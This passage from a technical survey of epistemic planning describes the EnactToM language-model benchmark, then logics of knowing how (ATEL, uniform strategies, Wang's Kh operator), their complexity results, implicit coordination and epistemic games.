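*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses classical planning to build a test for language models, which control agents in a simulated household. The agents have different information, can't enter every room and may send only a few messages. A goal might be that a bowl is on a table and that agent a knows that agent b knows this. To let a classical planner handle such goals, a compiler treats "b knows it" and "a knows that b knows it" as ordinary facts. It also adds an action in which b sees the bowl and actions in which b informs a, each of which uses up a message. If the planner finds a plan, the task is solvable. There are 300 tasks, split into a standard and a hard set, with knowledge nested up to three levels deep. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, attempted each task three times. On the hard set, they succeeded in only 3 to 8% of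 attempts, and no model solved any task all three times, although on average they correctly answered 45% of the questions asked at the end about what other agents knew. On the standard set, the best model succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. The hard set concentrates on the kinds of task that models of this generation had failed, which partly explains the low scores, and stronger models have come out since. The paper gives the size of each set as 150 tasks, but the overall percentages for solving a task at least once or all three times are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the results cover only 40. An attempt counts as successful if the bowl is on the table, whether or not a knows that b knows it. The score therefore measures how well the models use knowledge about each other to reach physical goals, and only the questions test the epistemic part.

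## Whether the agent knows how to do it, from 2002

The planners in section 10 return a plan to whoever runs them. But an agent who has to choose her own actions may know that some plan would work without knowing which one.

Suppose an examiner knows that a student has passed both logic and maths. The student may learn only one of the results today, and the office has decided which without telling either of them. The goal is for her to know the result the office has released and not the other one. Announcing "you passed logic" achieves this if the office has released the logic result, and "you passed maths" achieves it if the office has released the maths result. The examiner therefore knows that one of his announcements would work, but no announcement works in both situations. Neither he nor the student can tell the situations apart, so any announcement he makes from what he knows will leave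 her knowing the same results in both.

Section 5 introduced an operator for what a group can achieve by announcing things its members know. For the examiner e alone, write ⟨!e⟩φ. Two formulas then describe what he knows about his options:

- K_e⟨!e⟩φ means that he knows he has an announcement that makes φ true.
- ⟨!e⟩K_e φ means that he has an announcement after which he knows that φ is true.

The formula ⟨!e⟩K_e φ implies K_e⟨!e⟩φ, but not the other way round, as the two exam results show. The agent knows what he announces, so the announcement is true in every world he considers possible and deletes none of them. He will therefore know φ afterwards exactly when the same announcement makes φ true in all of these worlds. Philosophers call the knowledge in the first, stronger formula *de re* and the knowledge in the second *de dicto*.

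### Strategies that the agent can't follow

Moore had drawn this distinction for single agents and their actions (section 2), but logicians lost it when they began to study what groups can achieve against opposition. Alternating-time temporal logic, by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, has formulas such as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ, which means that agent a has a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the others do. In 2002 van der Hoek and Wooldridge added knowledge to this logic and called the result ATEL. An epistemic planning problem then becomes a model-checking problem. To find out whether a can get b to learn p, a program checks whether ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b p is true in a model of all the states and moves.

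A strategy in ATEL may prescribe different actions in states that the agent can't tell apart. A stranger facing the safe from section 2 has the strategy "in each state, dial the combination that opens the safe in that state", so according to ATEL he can open it. The formula "he knows that he can open it" is also true, because some strategy works in every state he considers possible. Moore had found the same mistake in McCarthy and Hayes's account.

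Wojciech Jamroga pointed out the problem in 2003. The obvious remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in all situations the agent can't tell apart. By itself, this isn't enough. "Dial 11L-22R-33L, whatever the situation" is a uniform strategy, and if 11L-22R-33L happens to be the combination, it opens the safe. One has to distinguish three conditions:

- Some uniform strategy works from the actual state.
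- The agent knows that some uniform strategy works, though it may be a different one in each state she considers possible.
- One uniform strategy works from every state she considers possible.

The stranger at the safe meets every condition except the last, which Jamroga and van der Hoek's 2004 logic can express. For a group, one must also specify who has to recognise the right strategy. It may be common knowledge among the members, they may have to pool what they know to identify it, or a leader may recognise it and give the others orders. Their logic has separate operators for these cases.

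In 2007, Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes found a simpler solution, which evaluates formulas at a set of states instead of a single state. An ordinary knowledge operator in front of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ checks each state separately, so the strategy can differ from state to state. Their operator for "constructive knowledge" evaluates ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ at the whole set, so the same strategy must work in every state.

ATEL's fast model-checking algorithm no longer works with these repairs. Model checking is NP-hard for uniform strategies that depend only on what the agents observe at the moment. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea proved in 2011 that it is undecidable if the agents remember everything.

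Logics of "seeing to it that", known as STIT logics, describe the choice an agent is making now, not what she could do. She sees to it that φ if φ is true in every outcome of her present choice, whatever the others choose. Versions that add knowledge, such as Jan Broersen's, can also distinguish doing something from doing it knowingly. If the examiner says "you passed logic" on a day when the office has released that result, he sees to it that the goal is reached, but not knowingly. John Horty and Eric Pacuit later added types of action to these logics. Without action types, a choice is only a set of possible outcomes, so one can't state that the examiner does the same thing in two different situations.

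### One plan for every possible situation

Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, made "knows how" a single operator instead of building it from strategies and knowledge. He drew on two familiar examples. A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play, although she can't do it now, so Wang made the precondition explicit. Somebody who wins the lottery has achieved his goal but didn't know how to win, so Wang also required that the plan can't fail.

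Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. One evaluates it on a map of states and moves, which represents what she knows about her actions and their effects. An action may lead from one state to several others, and she can't control which. The formula is true if and only if there is a finite sequence of actions that meets two conditions from every state where ψ is true:

1. She can always carry it out to the end. However the earlier actions turn out, the next one is possible.
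2. φ is true in every state where the sequence may end.

Suppose the examiner plans to call the student and then tell her the result. The call may not reach her, and he can tell her only if it does. She knows the result whenever he completes the plan, but he may get stuck after the first step. So this plan doesn't show that he knows how to inform her. One of Wang's maps has the same structure.

In another of Wang's examples, a symptom has two possible causes. Treatment *a* followed by *b* cures one of them, and *b* followed by *a* cures the other, but the wrong treatment may kill the patient. No single sequence works for both causes, so the doctor doesn't know how to cure a patient who has the symptom.

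The most important axiom is composition:

Kh(ψ, χ) ∧ Kh(χ, φ) → Kh(ψ, φ).

If she knows how to get from ψ to χ and from χ to φ, she can carry out one plan after the other. This relies on the requirement that she can always complete a plan, since otherwise she might never start the second.

Under another axiom, Kh(ψ, φ) is true if φ is true in every state where ψ is, because the agent can then do nothing. Two more axioms make Kh(ψ, φ) either true in every state or false in every state, so whether the agent knows how doesn't depend on the actual state. For example, a cook can know how to make a dish given the ingredients, even while she knows that they have run out.

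The logic needs no separate operator for "φ is true in every state", because Kh(¬φ, ⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction, already means this. A plan that the agent can always complete must end in some state, and ⊥ is true in no state. The agent can therefore know how to achieve ⊥ from the states where ¬φ is true only if there are no such states, which means that φ is true in every state.

Knowing how to achieve each of two things doesn't imply knowing how to achieve both at once. If Anne can speak only in front of everybody, she may know how to inform Bill by speaking and how to keep Cath ignorant by staying silent, but have no way to do both.

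Wang proved that his axioms are sound and complete. He also noted two consequences that philosophers may dislike. The agent knows how to do anything for which her map contains a suitable plan, however hard the plan is to find. She also "knows how" to digest her food, because it happens if she does nothing. One can exclude the digestion case by requiring that φ isn't already true wherever ψ is. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) addresses a related difficulty, that an agent may be unable to tell two of her plans apart. Its models group such plans, and the agent knows how only if all the plans in some group work.

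### Inventing actions and finding plans

Wang conjectured in 2015 that his logic is decidable. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (Areces, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that deciding whether a formula is true in some map is NP-complete. The best earlier method needed a more powerful class of algorithms because it had to check along the way that certain formulas were true in no map.

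The problem is comparatively easy because whoever constructs the map may invent actions. To make Kh(ψ, φ) true, they can add an action that leads from every ψ-state to every φ-state. This works if φ is true somewhere; otherwise, ψ has to be false everywhere. For Kh(ψ, φ) to be false, there must at least be a state where ψ is true and φ is false, since otherwise doing nothing would be enough to reach φ.

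A planner can't invent actions. To find out whether Kh(ψ, φ) is true in a given model, she has to look for a sequence of the actions she already has, and this problem is PSPACE-complete. Checking a formula in a given model is usually easier than deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. Here it is harder, which Areces and colleagues call very uncommon. Section 4 described a similar gap for protocols, where a satisfiability algorithm could choose the starting state along with the protocol.

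### Plans that stop early or branch

Wang's first condition is sometimes too strict. *Achieving while maintaining* (2016) gives the example of an old car whose engine starts after at most three turns of the key. The driver seems to know how to start it. But if it starts on the first turn, she can't finish the sequence "turn, turn, turn". A weaker version of the operator accepts a sequence if the goal is true wherever she stops, whether she has finished the sequence or can't continue.

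The same paper adds a third argument to the operator, for a condition that must stay true between the start and the end of the plan. For example, the condition could be that a secret does not leak at any stage. But the language has no operator for what other people know, so one would have to treat "Cath is ignorant" as a plain fact.

In both versions, the plan is a fixed sequence. If the doctor has a test that reveals the cause, he can cure the patient by testing and then choosing the treatment, but no fixed sequence does this. Raul Fervari, Andreas Herzig, Yanjun Li and Yanjing Wang therefore replaced sequences with branching strategies in 2017. A strategy must be uniform and always end in states where the agent knows that the goal is true. The operator no longer needs a precondition, because it is now about the states the agent considers possible. Composition becomes Kh Kh φ → Kh φ, meaning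 that if the agent knows how to reach a state where she knows how to achieve φ, she already knows how to achieve φ. This is close to Moore's rule for sequences.

The following table compares the definitions:

| What has to exist | Doctor without a test | Doctor with a test | Old car |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each situation, a strategy that works there (ATEL) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One sequence that she can always complete | No | No | No |
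| One sequence that can only halt at the goal | No | No | Yes |
| One strategy that branches on what she knows | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row fits ordinary usage best in these cases. Its entry for the car is "yes" because the driver can hear whether the engine is running.

### Planning what others will be able to do

If there is a Kh operator for each agent, one agent's goal can be for another to know how to do something. Suppose doctor 1 can run the test but can't treat the patient, while doctor 2 can give both treatments but can't run the test. Neither knows how to cure the patient. But doctor 1 can run the test and tell doctor 2 the result, so Kh_1 Kh_2 "the patient is cured" is true.

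*Knowing How to Plan* (Li and Wang 2021) called this higher-order epistemic planning and showed how to do it by model checking. The goal can also be that somebody lacks an ability. For example, agent 1 may want to make p true so that an adversary, agent 2, won't know how to make it false again. The formula Kh_1(p ∧ ¬Kh_2 ¬p) means that agent 1 knows how to do this.

The algorithm takes polynomial time on a finite map that also shows which states each agent can't tell apart, whereas checking Wang's original operator is PSPACE-complete. This is because a branching strategy needs one decision for each set of states the agent can't tell apart, and the map already lists these sets. Somebody who follows a fixed sequence without looking has to keep track of all the places where she may have ended up, and there can be exponentially many sets of possible places. Like van der Hoek and Wooldridge's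 method, the fast algorithm requires a complete map.

Li and Wang's 2024 article *Knowing How to Plan about Planning* also covers meta-level planning, meaning questions about planning problems themselves, such as whether agent 2 knows how to prevent everything that agent 1 knows how to achieve. Because the operators can appear anywhere in a formula, the same model checker can answer questions about combinations of planning problems.

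### Joint plans without prior agreement

When several agents carry out a plan together, it isn't enough for the person who thought of it to know that it works. Thorsten Engesser, Thomas Bolander and colleagues studied such cases in 2017 under the name of implicit coordination. In one of their examples, Anne is going on holiday and Bob wants to use her apartment while she is away. She thinks of this plan:

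1. Anne puts the key under the doormat.
2. Bob takes the key from under the doormat.
3. Bob opens the door.

Anne knows that these actions would get Bob into the apartment. But when he arrives, he won't know where the key is, so he won't know that he can carry out step 2. If Anne calls him after step 1 and tells him, the plan becomes implicitly coordinated. Write ⟨x⟩φ for "action x is possible and leads to φ". The condition is then

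K_Anne⟨hide⟩ K_Anne⟨call⟩ K_Bob⟨take⟩ K_Bob⟨open⟩ "Bob is inside".

Whoever acts next must know that her action is possible and that it leads to a state where the next person will know the same about his own action. The plan includes communication only because somebody would otherwise lack the knowledge to continue. The goal is just to get Bob through the door, and the call to him is a means to that goal.

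Since each agent can work out what to do next, they needn't agree on a plan beforehand. Each can plan from their own point of view, act, and plan again after the others have acted. This can still fail if several plans are possible. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues showed in 2018 that lazy agents, who prefer plans in which somebody else acts next, may wait for each other forever. Eager agents may keep acting without ever reaching the goal.

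### Games on epistemic states

Other people may also try to stop the plan. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) turns epistemic planning into a game in which players take turns and each move is an event from an event model. One side wins if it reaches a state where a given epistemic goal is true.

They studied two kinds of game. In the simpler kind, a controller plays against an environment, and both know the exact state. The agents mentioned in the goal only watch. In the other kind, the agents play in two teams, and each has to choose her moves by a uniform strategy. Everyone knows whose turn it is, and a player always knows which moves are open to her. The results depend on the available actions:

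| Actions | A plan without opposition | Controller against environment | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Public actions that may change facts | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any actions whose conditions and effects are about plain facts | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| All actions | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

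EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. As in section 7, public announcements are the easiest case because they can only delete worlds.

The undecidable case in the third row arises even with just two agents, a and b, against one opponent. In each round the opponent feeds two bits into a simple machine. Agent a sees only the first bit and b sees only the second. Each agent then feeds in a bit of their own, and the team wins if the machine reaches certain states. To choose well, each agent has to guess how the other will respond to bits that only the other has seen. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether the team has a winning strategy.

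The problem becomes decidable again if the team's members can be ordered so that each can distinguish everything the next one can. This isn't possible in the game with the machine, because each member sees something the other doesn't.

The question about the safe comes up again in the result for teams with public actions. Everybody sees every move, so two histories that a player can't tell apart must have begun in different worlds. If a strategy has to win only from the actual starting world, as in the controller's game, uniformity rules out no strategies, and a lucky guess counts as one. But after the algorithm of Maubert and colleagues chooses a move for a player on the team, it checks that the team can still win from every world she can't rule out, and it does the same for the next player. Within the team, this is the condition for implicit coordination, so the players can recognise the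 strategies it finds as winning. The entries in the table are the same under either definition.

### Naming the plan

Section 1 described a protocol logic as a language for stating and proving that a given protocol brings about a given goal. Most logics of knowing how don't do this. Kh(ψ, φ) is true if there is a suitable plan, but the formula doesn't mention the plan. Areces and colleagues count this omission among the logic's main attractions. A general proof of Kh(ψ, φ), such as one by composition from two other statements, therefore provides no instructions that people could follow, although a model checker can recover the plan for a particular map.

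The dynamic logic of Yu and colleagues can do both. For the lost spy from section 6, K[r][u]Safe means that she knows she will be safe after moving right and then up, provided that she can make these moves. The language also allows choice, repetition and tests of what she knows, so one can write the search for a plan as the program "repeatedly choose an action that you know you can perform, and perform it". A fixed plan exists if and only if some run of this program ends with her knowing that she is safe. Yu and colleagues showed that deciding whether such a plan exists takes only polynomial memory for a map that lists all the states. But the logic has a single agent, so it can't express the goal that Bill learns something and Cath doesn't.

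Pacuit and Simon, in *Reasoning with Protocols under Imperfect Information*, asked what an agent can achieve by committing herself to a named protocol. Their basic protocols are finite trees of actions, which can be combined by sequence, choice and repetition. They call a protocol enabled if its actions will be possible when their turn comes, and subjectively enabled if the agent is also certain of this at every stage. Suppose the protocol is "do *a* and then *c*, or do *b* and then *d*", where *c* is possible only after *a*, and *d* only after *b*. Suppose also that after the first step she no longer knows which action she took. The protocol is enabled, but she can't knowingly follow it.

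Their logic separates several statements that are easy to confuse. Write ⟨π⟩_all φ for "following π guarantees φ" and ⟨π⟩_K φ for "she can knowingly follow π and be certain that it guarantees φ". In one of their examples, Bob chooses *x* or *y*, and Ann then chooses *a* or *b* without seeing what he did. She wins with *a* after *x* and with *b* after *y*. Let s be the strategy "*a* after *x*, *b* after *y*":

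| Formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨s⟩_all win | The strategy guarantees that Ann wins | Yes |
| K_Ann⟨s⟩_all win | Ann knows this | Yes |
| ⟨s⟩_K win | Ann can use the strategy to make sure that she wins | No |

The examiner at the start of this section didn't know which announcement would work. Ann knows which strategy works and can describe it, but she can't use it because it depends on something she won't see. So knowing which plan works is enough only if the agent can follow it.

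Composition takes the form ⟨π₁; π₂⟩_K φ ↔ ⟨π₁⟩_K⟨π₂⟩_K φ, where π₁; π₂ is π₁ followed by π₂. Unlike in Wang's axiom, the combined plan appears explicitly in the formula. One can also write "π is subjectively enabled" as a formula. Pacuit and Simon gave a complete set of axioms and proved that satisfiability is decidable.

They also extended the logic to several agents. Some actions, such as lifting a piano, then need more than one person, and everyone involved has to know that the action is possible. They mention a stricter alternative, in which this has to be common knowledge, and a looser one, in which distributed knowledge is enough. With a knowledge operator for each agent, the goal can be that Bill knows p and Cath doesn't, so this version comes close to the protocol logic of section 1. But it leaves out tests, so it can't express a rule such as "if you know whether you are dirty, say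 so". Pacuit and Simon expected that tests would be easy to add. Their logic doesn't find protocols, though, because someone has to supply π before there is a formula to check.
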